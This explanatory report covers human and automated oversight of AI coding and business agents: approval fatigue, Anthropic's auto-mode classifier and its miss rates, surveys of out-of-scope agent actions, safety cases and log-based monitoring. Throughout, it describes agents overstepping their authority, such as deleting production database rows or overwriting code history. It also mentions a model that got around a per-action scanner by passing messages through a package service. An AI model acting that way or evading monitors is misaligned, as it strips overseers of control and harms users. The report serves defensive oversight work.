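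*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes similar growth at three of Anthropic's customers. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, usually runs three or four coding sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. An agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and produced three sets of proposed code changes. Garner Health gave the coding agent Claude Code to all 550 employees, connected it to the company's customer, support and data systems, and encourages everyone to spend about two hours a week automating repetitive work. These are a vendor's success stories, so they illustrate the growth but can't show how common it is.

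All three companies use auto mode, a setting in which another AI model, instead of the user, decides whether most risky actions may go ahead. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Hand-offs between agents make it harder to tell what a person asked for. Anthropic points out in its March engineering post on auto mode that an agent treats an instruction from another agent as though it came from the user. Suppose a manager asks the invoice agent to "sort out" a dispute, and the invoice agent tells the contracts agent to offer the supplier a settlement. Someone who reviews only the contracts agent sees a clear order and has no reason to doubt that the manager gave it.

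A team may also drop an approval step because its reviewers have never had to refuse anything. Suppose a reviewer has approved 200 requests of one type without finding a problem. If she would have noticed every bad request, a statistical rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the share of bad requests at 3/200, or 1.5%. At 60 requests a day, that would still allow nearly one bad request a day. The limit is looser if she misses some. If n is the number of requests and c is the share of bad ones she would catch, then

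upper limit ≈ 3 / (n × c)

If c is 0.14, roughly the catch rate in a controlled test described below, her clean record is compatible with one request in nine being bad. Errors that come to light later, such as through a supplier's complaint, would make the record more informative. But the record covers only the kind of request she has seen, so the company can learn little about foreign invoices from two hundred domestic ones.

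### Approval load

The time available for each request depends on the reviewer's time T, the number of cases N and the share of cases p that need approval:

time per request = T / (N × p)

The invoice company's reviewer has 30 minutes a day to review requests. At launch there were six requests a day, which allowed five minutes for each. There are now 60, which allows half a minute, and opening the contract to check a price could take longer than that.

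To get back to five minutes per request, the company would have to provide five hours of review time a day or cut the share of cases that need approval from 25% to 2.5%. If it does neither, the reviewer may read six requests properly and approve the other 54 without doing so. If one of the 60 is harmful and she picks her six at random, she has a 10% chance of properly reading the harmful one.

More requests can mean less protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment about two guards, programs that decide when a coding agent must ask for permission. One requires five requests in a session and the other requires 300. The person who gets five requests reads each one, while the person who gets 300 is approving out of habit by the time a malicious action appears. The example assumes that the malicious action is among the five. A guard that required few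 requests, but for the wrong actions, would be worse than one that required them constantly.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests sorting actions by risk so that some proceed freely, some need approval and some are never allowed. It also suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, so the user makes one considered decision early. Both are proposals for future studies to test.

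Extra time helps a reviewer only if the request contains enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and traces 105 partly to problems with user review. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make the action's effect clear (a few cases fall into both groups). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. A reviewer with five minutes would catch a problem only if she opened the script. All the reports concern damage, so they can't show how often review works.

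### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines millions of interactions from Claude Code and the public API, dating from late 2025 to early 2026, to see how much freedom people give agents. The Claude Code data contains complete sessions, almost all of them software work. The API data covers thousands of customers that connect their own programs to Claude, but Anthropic could analyse only single tool calls, not whole runs. Claude did much of the classifying because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the material.

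In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed close to 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic thinks the decline may be due to an influx of new users and a return from holiday projects to more narrowly defined office work.

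The growth was therefore in rare, long turns. A company with 50 developers who each start 40 turns a day would still see about two turns a day from the longest 0.1%. An operator who based an oversight plan on the typical turn would have planned for less than a minute of unsupervised work.

Supervision also varied with the user's experience and with the difficulty of the task:

| Measure | New users or simple tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
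|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| API tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (complex tasks) |

The first two rows concern Claude Code. The percentages in the third row are probably too high, because Anthropic found in its checks that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the drop to 67% is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

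The comparison by experience doesn't show whether individual users change. Everyone contributes to the early part of the curve, but only the heaviest users reach 750 sessions, and they may have preferred automatic approval from the start. The data covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in mid-February must have averaged at least about five a day. Researchers would have to follow the same users from their first session to find out whether they change.

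Product settings may also explain part of the difference. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some users may have taken a while to find the setting they wanted. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that this applies to every plan from version 2.1.283. A company that had counted on its developers to approve each command could lose that control through a software update. Administrators who know about the change can prevent this by setting the default themselves.

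### Active supervision or inattention

Anthropic interprets its results as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also says oversight is changing form, but it treats as a serious weakness approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without scrutiny because there are so many. Usage data from Anthropic's own staff give some support to the optimistic view. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, although Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded.

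The agent does some of this work itself by stopping to ask for clarification. Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but an agent that is confident and wrong won't ask.

The less optimistic interpretation is that people stop paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users must do their own work while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. Once the requests become routine, users fall back on quick, habitual thinking. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry.

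The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% shows that experienced users are watching Claude work, but not that they are looking for danger. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected something. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Most of these reasons concern progress and quality, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

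Interruptions might also replace refusals. A new user can refuse an action when the prompt appears, while a user on automatic approval can object only by interrupting. The interruption rate could therefore rise while the total number of objections stays the same or falls. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

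*From Delegation to Action Approval* hypothesizes that developers who watch the agent's output and interrupt when necessary read approval requests less closely. It also hypothesizes that everyone reads the requests less closely as they accumulate in a session. Nobody has yet tested either hypothesis in that form. If the first is right, a developer could be good at noticing when the code goes wrong and still approve a dangerous command without reading it.

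### What a 93% approval rate can show

The 93% approval rate cited earlier is Anthropic's March figure for permission prompts in Claude Code, and by August the figure was 97%. Such a rate depends on how many requests deserve a refusal as well as on how carefully people read them. If b is the share of requests that the user should refuse, c the share of those that the user does refuse, and f the share of harmless requests that the user refuses anyway, then

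approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − c)

An approval rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches bad requests. If 7% of requests are bad, a reviewer who refuses exactly those approves 93%. If only one request in 1,000 is bad, a careless reviewer who refuses a tenth of the bad requests and, for reasons of taste, 7% of the harmless ones also approves about 93%.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, but refuse only 3% of individual permission requests. People are evidently willing to say no when they have something substantial to consider. However, rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a different approach, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people would catch.

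Many users no longer see some approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking, and that share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Some rules were very broad, such as one allowing any Python program, which can do almost anything the user can. Another 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Anyone relying on approval prompts to protect these users needs to know which ones they still see.

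### A controlled test of human review

To measure attention directly, researchers need requests known to be dangerous. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, and the vendor recorded each tester's decision. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier that makes the decisions in auto mode.

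The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's totals imply the following overlap:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Adding a person to review everything would therefore have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, and would have required a prompt for every action. A reviewer who saw only a few difficult cases might do better, but the test didn't cover that arrangement.

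Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits approval fatigue. But fatigue can't explain why they approved about 83% at the beginning, when they had little reason to be tired. The testers may not have read or understood the commands, or may not have cared much about a project that wasn't theirs. Shortening the sessions would not prevent most of the approvals.

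The fall from 17% to 5% may also reflect differences between people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked quickly throughout, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor randomly assigned the position of the dangerous prompt. Developers with real customers to protect might read more carefully than paid testers, although they will also have seen many more harmless prompts. Anthropic used the results to justify its new default, and no independent group appears to have repeated the test. Still, human review would have to work several times better in practice than in this test to match the classifier on commands like these.

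Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Such harm included deleted rows in a production database. In this comparison, the users had chosen the mode themselves. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto, a business software company, who leaves auto mode and checks every call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even when manual review is better than auto mode's checks.

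### Anthropic's action classifier

In auto mode, the classifier makes the decision a user would otherwise make at a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's explanation in March, actions that only read files go ahead automatically, as do edits inside the current project and anything the user's narrower rules allow. Auto mode ignores broad rules, such as one allowing any Python program. The classifier, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges everything else in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is tuned to be cautious. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the case before deciding.

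The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier also receives the earlier calls in the session, so it can take some account of their sequence. The scanner that OpenAI's long-running model got around could not do this because it checked each action separately.

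When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the decision goes back to the user. The classifier also checks tasks that one agent passes to another and can refuse them. It reviews the second agent's actions again when the work comes back, but at that point it only adds a warning.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real overeager actions, in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised.

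| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduces mistaken blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but lets more overeager actions through. Anthropic accepted that trade-off to keep interruptions low. A company makes the same choice when it shortens its list of actions that need approval.

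The 17% corresponds to about nine missed actions, so it is imprecise. If p is the share missed and n the number of actions, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.173 ± 0.103

or about 7% to 28%. The Wilson method, which suits small samples better, gives 9% to 30%. Neither interval allows for the way Anthropic collected the 52 actions. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. The set also favours people in any comparison, because it includes actions that people had already caught.

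In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent would overwrite the code's shared history. In other cases, the classifier treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. People make the same mistake when they drop an approval step after a few good results.

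The classifier is more likely to miss at least one overeager action in a longer run. At a miss rate of 17%, if an agent attempts five such actions and the misses are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%. A company that doubles its agents' workload without changing the classifier should expect roughly twice as many harmful actions to get past it.

Other tests suggest that the classifier has become better at resisting attacks but still struggles with vague requests. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and after Anthropic strengthened it in response, its miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that on AmPermBench, a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous requests, automated permission systems missed some actions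 that exceeded the user's authority. Requests like "sort out the dispute" are ambiguous in the same way.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Some of its customers set their own exceptions. The engineer at Nuro checks code reviews himself before they go to colleagues, and a manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages. I think reserving human review for selected actions is the more sensible use of a reviewer, since a person who sees three requests a day has time to read them. But someone has to update the list of exceptions when the agent takes on new work.

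### Surveys on removed approvals and unplanned actions

Evidence from outside coding comes mostly from vendors' surveys. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* covers one from Illumio, which sells software for containing intrusions. Of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% said that AI now decides and acts on its own where a person would have had to sign off a year earlier. Many organisations have therefore relaxed some approval requirements, but a respondent could say yes on the basis of a single type of action, and some of the work may be work that nobody had previously considered giving to an AI. Roughly three in ten respondents would let an agent change a production environment without anyone checking.

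Most organisations haven't given up approval altogether. In a survey that Token Security commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review the riskier ones. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% had fully autonomous agents. These results are compatible with Illumio's, because a company can remove approval from routine actions and keep it for the rest. But a routine task may become risky as the work grows, and someone has to notice the change and add the task to those that people review.

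Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates ran it for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. The 65% consists of 29% whose organisations suffered a measurable impact and 36% who caught a near miss. TechInformed reports that just over a third knew of no out-of-scope actions. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* describes the 29% as a share of the affected companies, but the two figures add up to 65% only if both are shares of all respondents.

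The near misses are mildly encouraging, because someone or something stopped those actions before they did harm. But only 32% of respondents said they could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% said they needed hours and manual work. The research firm attributes the incidents to a widening gap between the permissions agents hold and those their tasks need. This explanation is plausible, but a single survey can't establish it.

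Salt Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals. According to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, 49.8% of them had confirmed or suspected that an agent took an unintended or unauthorised action in the previous 12 months. In 77% of cases, respondents said their agents chained actions across other agents, tools and APIs in sequences that no single team had designed.

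Agents by definition choose their own sequence of actions, so the 77% partly reflects agents working as intended. A chain becomes a bigger concern when it crosses several teams' systems, because each team may have approved its own part without considering the whole. Only 12.5% of respondents could consistently trace an agent's path from the first instruction to the outcome, and more than six in ten thought it would take hours or days to reconstruct what one agent had done the previous day. If that reconstruction took the invoice company two days, the agent would have handled another 480 cases before anyone knew what had gone wrong.

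## Writing assumptions down as checks

When the invoice company launched its agent, its designers expected the reviewer to have about five minutes for each request. If they had written that figure down, someone could have checked it each week against the number of requests arriving. They didn't, and nobody had noticed the prediction failing by the time the reviewer had 30 seconds per request. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long recorded such predictions in a document called a safety case.

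### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three elements. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, evidence is test results and other established facts, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

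For the invoice agent, one claim could be that no large payment goes out until a person has checked it. The argument is that the ledger holds every large payment until the reviewer approves it, and that she compares each one with its purchase order before she approves it. The evidence is a test of the hold and a record of her first weeks, when she spent five minutes on each request. Six months later, the hold still works and the record of those weeks is still accurate, but the claim is probably false because the argument relied on an assumption nobody had stated, that she would have enough time.

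In older industries, engineers largely settle a safety case once they have validated the design, and reopen it at the next design change or certification. Lee and colleagues explain that this approach works poorly for AI systems because developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, and a supplier may update the model outside the control of the company that uses it.

The owners of a dynamic safety case revise it as data arrives from the running system. Engineers first developed the idea for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous machines. Cârlan and colleagues applied it to advanced AI models in 2024. They proposed both a system for managing safety cases as they change and a form of argument that software can check.

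Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, set out how this could work in three phases:

- **Design.** Engineers build the argument and mark each assumption that someone will have to monitor, with an identifier that links it to a monitor and its logs.
- **Operation.** If incoming data violates an assumption, the software marks the claim as reopened and attaches the log. A second type of monitor keeps a confidence score for each claim and reopens it if the score falls below a set level, such as 0.95.
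- **Evolution.** After an update, a new feature or a persistent alert, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They produce new evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones, ranking the work by its cost and by the claim's importance to safety.

Suppose the invoice company adds the agent that specialises in contracts. The claim that the ledger holds large payments would stay valid, but the claim that the agents can reach only four destinations would be uncertain until someone tested the new agent's connections. Sorting the claims this way saves the company from rebuilding the whole argument, but it is hard to do well. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey by Cârlan and Gallina, which found that engineers maintain safety cases mostly by hand, at high cost and with frequent errors, and tend to overestimate how much a change affects.

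Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design phase of their framework, and they demonstrate it on an imagined robot that patrols a nuclear store. The framework is a plausible way to organise the work, but they have not tested whether its monitors catch broken assumptions or how often the monitors would reopen a claim needlessly.

### The parts of a check

A company can monitor an assumption without building a full safety case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots, lists what each monitored assumption needs: a signal that updates at a known rate, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and someone with the authority to act. The same parts suit a software agent. The invoice company could have written these four entries at launch, one for each control:

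| Control | Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Response and deadline | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent connects only to the mailbox, purchase orders, ledger and team message service | The network log, read continuously, and a daily attempt to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox | One connection to any other destination, or one successful attempt | Software cuts the agent's network access within a minute; the engineer finds the cause and checks unfinished cases within one working day | The engineer who runs the sandbox |
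| Credential | The work needs only the four foreseen permissions | A nightly list of the permissions the agent used | One use of any other permission | Approve or remove the permission by the end of the next working day | The accounts manager |
| Approval step | The reviewer has time to read each request | Her available minutes divided by the number of requests, calculated daily | A weekly average below three minutes | Add review time or limit the agent's caseload within one working day | The head of finance |
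| Human oversight | Someone who would recognise a wrong payment reads the day's list before the money leaves | The time at which the finance supervisor signs the list | No signature one hour before the payment run | Hold the run at once, and have the supervisor or her deputy read the list that day | The financial controller |

The credential entry would have raised an alarm the first time the agent opened a supplier contract. The approval entry would also have raised one early. Thirty minutes a day is enough to review ten requests at an average of three minutes each. If daily requests rose from 6 to 60 by the same number each week, they would have passed ten after about two weeks, or after about six if they rose by the same percentage.

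The sandbox entry would have raised an alarm when the agent first used the exchange-rate service, unless the staff had amended the entry beforehand. Either way, someone would have had to consider the new destination and could have asked what else it contacts. That question would have mattered more for the document-conversion service, because the addresses it fetches don't appear in the agent's network log.

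*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that any threshold trades false alarms, which wear down people's trust in the monitor, against missed problems. A threshold of one can work for the sandbox and the credential because the event should never happen. Thresholds are harder to set for counts that vary from day to day, which may need a statistical test to separate a real change from noise.

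The response also needs care, because stopping is not always safe. A robot that halts while carrying a load may drop it. If the company cuts off the invoice agent after it enters a payment but before it marks the invoice as processed, the next run may pay the supplier twice. The sandbox entry therefore requires the engineer to check unfinished cases.

### Why "the agent behaves as intended" cannot be checked

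A company could not replace all four entries with the single assumption that the agent behaves as intended, because nobody could fill in the rest of the row. A log contains actions but not the designers' intentions, so there is no signal to compare and no value at which to raise an alarm. When the agent opens a contract to settle a disputed price, the accounts team may welcome its initiative while the security team calls it a breach, and the log would be consistent with both views.

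A conventional software test compares a program with an explicit requirement, but goals for agents, such as "escalate appropriately" and "use tools safely", are incomplete and depend on context. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of five mismatches between ordinary software testing and agents.

The company can replace the vague sentence with predictions that someone could disprove using a log. For example, it could predict that the agent opens a contract only when an invoice and its purchase order show different prices, never changes a supplier's bank details without approval, and sends every mismatch above a set sum to the reviewer. These predictions leave out some of what the designers meant, such as the tone of a message to a supplier, so a person still has to read examples to judge the rest.

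### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is one of ten principles for managing agents in the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. It means continuing to check that an agent behaves as it did when it was validated, and it applies to the agent's accumulated state, including its memory, as well as its actions. The entries above cover actions but not memory, so a company whose agent stores facts about its users would need at least one more entry to check what the agent stores.

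The report divides the work among several parties. Developers should check new information before the agent adds it to long-term memory, and keep restore points so an operator can undo a bad change. The company deploying the agent should separate its sessions and set the thresholds for stepping in. The cloud provider should clear each session's data when it ends. Whoever monitors the agent should do so independently, without relying on the agent's own reports.

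Independence is harder when the monitor is another AI agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* warns that such a monitor has the same reliability problems as the agent it supervises, and treats designing monitors that fail independently as an open problem. All four invoice entries avoid this by using network records, counts and times. These checks are cruder than a model that reads the whole run, but an agent cannot prevent an alarm through persuasion.

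According to the companion report, the evidence for its principles varies considerably. The evidence supports runtime assurance more as a goal for operators than as a tested method.

### What to log

Most of these signals come from a record of the agent's actions. Each record needs six items, shown here for the day the invoice agent opened a contract:

| Item | Example | What the company cannot check without it |
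|---|---|---|
| The agent's identity, separate from the user's | Invoice agent, acting for the accounts team | Whether the agent keeps to its four permissions, since its activity is mixed with that of the staff |
| Resource | The contract with a paper supplier | Whether a familiar permission now reaches something new, such as a subsidiary's ledger |
| Action | Read | Whether consequential actions trigger an approval request, since reading and changing a record look alike |
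| Permission used | Read supplier contracts, from the accounts role | Whether the agent still needs each permission, and which grant to remove |
| Task | Invoice 4417, disputed price | Whether the agent is still doing the work its designers foresaw |
| Approval | None required | Whether the reviewer had time to read the request, and whether an action that needed approval went ahead without it |

Many companies would fail at the first item, since most respondents in the Cloud Security Alliance survey could not very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. If the invoice agent signs in as the accounts manager, she will set off the credential check every day by reading contracts herself, and she will soon ignore it. The usual remedy is to give the agent its own identity and have it record whom it is acting for.

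When one agent passes work to another, the record of which task the work belongs to has to go with it. Reading a contract and emailing a supplier are both ordinary actions, and they are worth questioning only if they belong to the same case. If the contracts agent reads the document under one case number and the invoice agent sends the email under another, an investigator will find two routine records with nothing to connect them.

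For the approval, the company should keep a record of what the reviewer saw, what she decided and how long the request was open. The oversight entry also depends on the supervisor's signature on the daily list, a record that the agent does not produce.

### How far practice is from this

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a broad account of the difficulties. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The workshops drew 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. (These add up to 216, although the same document gives a total of over 250.)

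Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether its service stays consistent
- human factors, including the quality of its interactions with people
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws and rules
- large-scale impacts on society

The functionality category uses almost the same phrase as the uncheckable assumption. Participants had already had trouble checking it. They asked how to establish baselines and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review.

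Participants also found the other parts of a check missing. Many were unsure what to monitor, and those who knew had trouble collecting logs from systems spread across different machines. Identifiers for agents are not yet standardised, which makes unexpected activity harder to trace. Some participants did not know what the plan was if a monitor found an anomaly. Others asked who should do the monitoring, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

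More detailed logs would carry risks of their own. The times and details of an agent's activity may reveal something about its user even if the agent's identifier does not. The law may also bar companies from sharing logs that contain personal data.

The workshops show what specialists found difficult, but not how many companies lack a baseline or a responsible person. They also took place before most of the growth in agents during 2026, so some of the gaps may have narrowed. The research literature suggests the gaps have not closed. Mirto and colleagues mapped 262 papers published up to March 2026. Of these, 105 were mainly about agents' behaviour and only 14 were about whether validation holds over time. Most papers on monitoring offered local safeguards without linking a requirement to evidence from the running system. However, a single reviewer chose the papers, and companies may be doing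 work that they don't publish.

### A study of agent configuration files

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, looked for written limits in 10,008 public GitHub repositories. These repositories contained 6,145 files that configure coding agents, often with instructions in ordinary language. Only 31 of these files (0.5%) declared the agent's permissions, compared with 33% of the files that define automated workflows on GitHub. About 58% of the agent files had no recorded changes after their first commit, compared with 14% of the workflow files.

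Neither result proves that the agents lacked controls. A team can restrict an agent through its sandbox, its credentials or settings that an administrator manages elsewhere, and none of these has to appear in the file. The software that searched for permissions was also wrong in six of its 37 matches, and it may have missed real declarations because the formats have no standard way to write them. Even a real declaration would not prove that a control existed, because a sentence telling the model which tools to use does not stop it from using others.

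A file with one commit may be new. The median agent file was four months old, while the median workflow file was 17 months old. After adjusting for age, the difference in commits is much smaller, with a median of 0.4 a month for agent files and 0.6 for workflow files. A file may also have been reviewed without a new commit because nothing needed correcting.

Madatha regards widespread copying as the study's firmest finding, with 10.1% of configuration files duplicated exactly across independent repositories. Copying would matter here because a copied file contains another team's assumptions. But that percentage covers all 30,581 configuration files, four-fifths of which were ordinary workflow files, so it doesn't show how often people copy agent files. Madatha works for a technology company, Happiest Minds, and uses the study to argue for a tool he built. The results show that teams rarely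 record an agent's limits in the most obvious place, at least in public code.

### Assumptions nobody wrote down

The main objection to relying on checks is that people can write down only the assumptions they notice. OpenAI's engineers could have listed their package service as an approved destination without thinking to add that agents must not exchange messages through it. A company with four well-kept entries may also feel safer than it should. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) accepts part of this objection. It argues for making critical assumptions visible without trying to capture every background belief, and treats tracking them as necessary but not sufficient.

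An entry can catch departures the designers didn't foresee if it lists the expected resources and treats the use of any other as a departure. The credential entry does this, so it would have caught the agent reading contracts even though it doesn't mention them. An entry that listed forbidden resources, such as payroll, would have missed the contracts. But a list of expected resources can't detect a new use of a resource already on it, which is what happened with the package service.

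To find such uses, someone has to read whole runs without a checklist and note anything surprising. Ideally, the reader should not be one of the designers, who may share blind spots. Asking staff what they now use the agent for also helps, since they may know about a new task long before it shows up in a count.

Open-ended review finds common surprises more reliably than rare ones. Suppose someone reads 20 of the invoice agent's cases a week, chosen at random. If a new behaviour occurs in 5% of cases, she has a 64% chance of reading an example in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks. If it occurs in one case in 1,000, she has only a 63% chance of reading an example within 50 weeks. She also has to recognise the behaviour when she reads it. She can add what she finds as a new entry, much as OpenAI turned its model's failures into evaluations.

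*Accountable partial understanding* also recommends keeping a register of residual unknowns. The invoice company might record that nobody knows which addresses the conversion service contacts, or how the agent handles an invoice in a language the reviewer can't read. Each item should have an owner and a review date, or nobody will update the register.

The company can also test its checks by deliberately breaking an assumption and seeing who notices. *Accountable partial understanding* suggests changing a tool's permissions, altering a prompt or removing part of the log, then observing whether the system identifies the affected claims and narrows the agent's authority if necessary. Removing part of the log is especially useful for the invoice company. If the nightly list of permissions arrives empty because logging failed, the credential check will stay silent, as it does after a day when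 the agent kept to its four permissions.

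## Detecting change in an agent's access and activity logs

The invoice agent takes six actions per case and now adds 1,440 records a day to its log, more than anyone will read. Software has to reduce those records to a few numbers that show whether the agent's access has changed. The simplest method compares lists of permissions. More sensitive methods compare how often the agent uses each permission, or add up small changes until they are large enough to detect.

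### Comparing sets of permissions

An auditor who has the expected set A, the granted set G and the used set U can calculate two shares:

unused share = permissions in G but not in U / all permissions in G

unforeseen share = permissions in U but not in A / all permissions in U

| Invoice agent | At launch | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Unused share of granted permissions | 6 of 10 (60%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
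| Unforeseen share of used permissions | 0 of 4 (0%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |

The unused share is a common measure of over-privilege. The invoice agent has improved by this measure, even though its work has moved further from its design. Each time the agent starts using a permission that nobody expected it to use, the unused share falls and the unforeseen share rises. If it used all 12 of its permissions, the unused share would be zero and the unforeseen share would be 67%.

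Removing unused permissions doesn't close the gap either. If the company removed the five the agent doesn't use, the unused share would fall to zero, but the unforeseen share would stay at 43%. Removal would still be worthwhile because it limits what the agent can start using next, but the company needs to track both shares.

Set comparison needs no statistics and can detect an unforeseen permission from a single use. The result depends on the period the log covers. If the agent corrects supplier records only at the end of each quarter, a one-month log will usually show that permission as unused. The result also depends on how the company maintains A. If the accounts manager decides that reading contracts is part of the job, she can add that permission to A, and the unforeseen share falls to 2 of 7, or 29%. But if software automatically adds every newly used permission to A, the unforeseen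 share will always be zero.

Sets also ignore quantity. An agent that opens one contract a month and an agent that opens fifty a day have the same U.

### Comparing frequencies

To include quantity, the company can compare the share of calls that go to each resource. Suppose it groups the agent's calls into five types, with the three unforeseen permissions together in the last:

| | Mailbox | Purchase orders | Ledger | Team messages | Everything else |
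|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at launch | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Share after six months | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

distance = ½ × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0 + 0 + 0.20) = 0.20

The measure runs from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no overlap). Here, a fifth of the calls would have to change type for the two periods to match. The formula halves the sum because each call that moves from one type to another would otherwise count twice.

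The distance doesn't capture every important change. If one call in 10,000 changes a supplier's bank details, that call can move the distance by at most 0.0001, although it may matter more than all the others. The company therefore needs a separate rule for rare, serious actions. The distance also doesn't reflect the growth from 40 cases a day to 240, because it compares shares of calls, not the number of calls. It leaves out the order of the calls and the values the agent enters. It cannot detect a change in a tool's code either, so the company has to re-check the tool itself.

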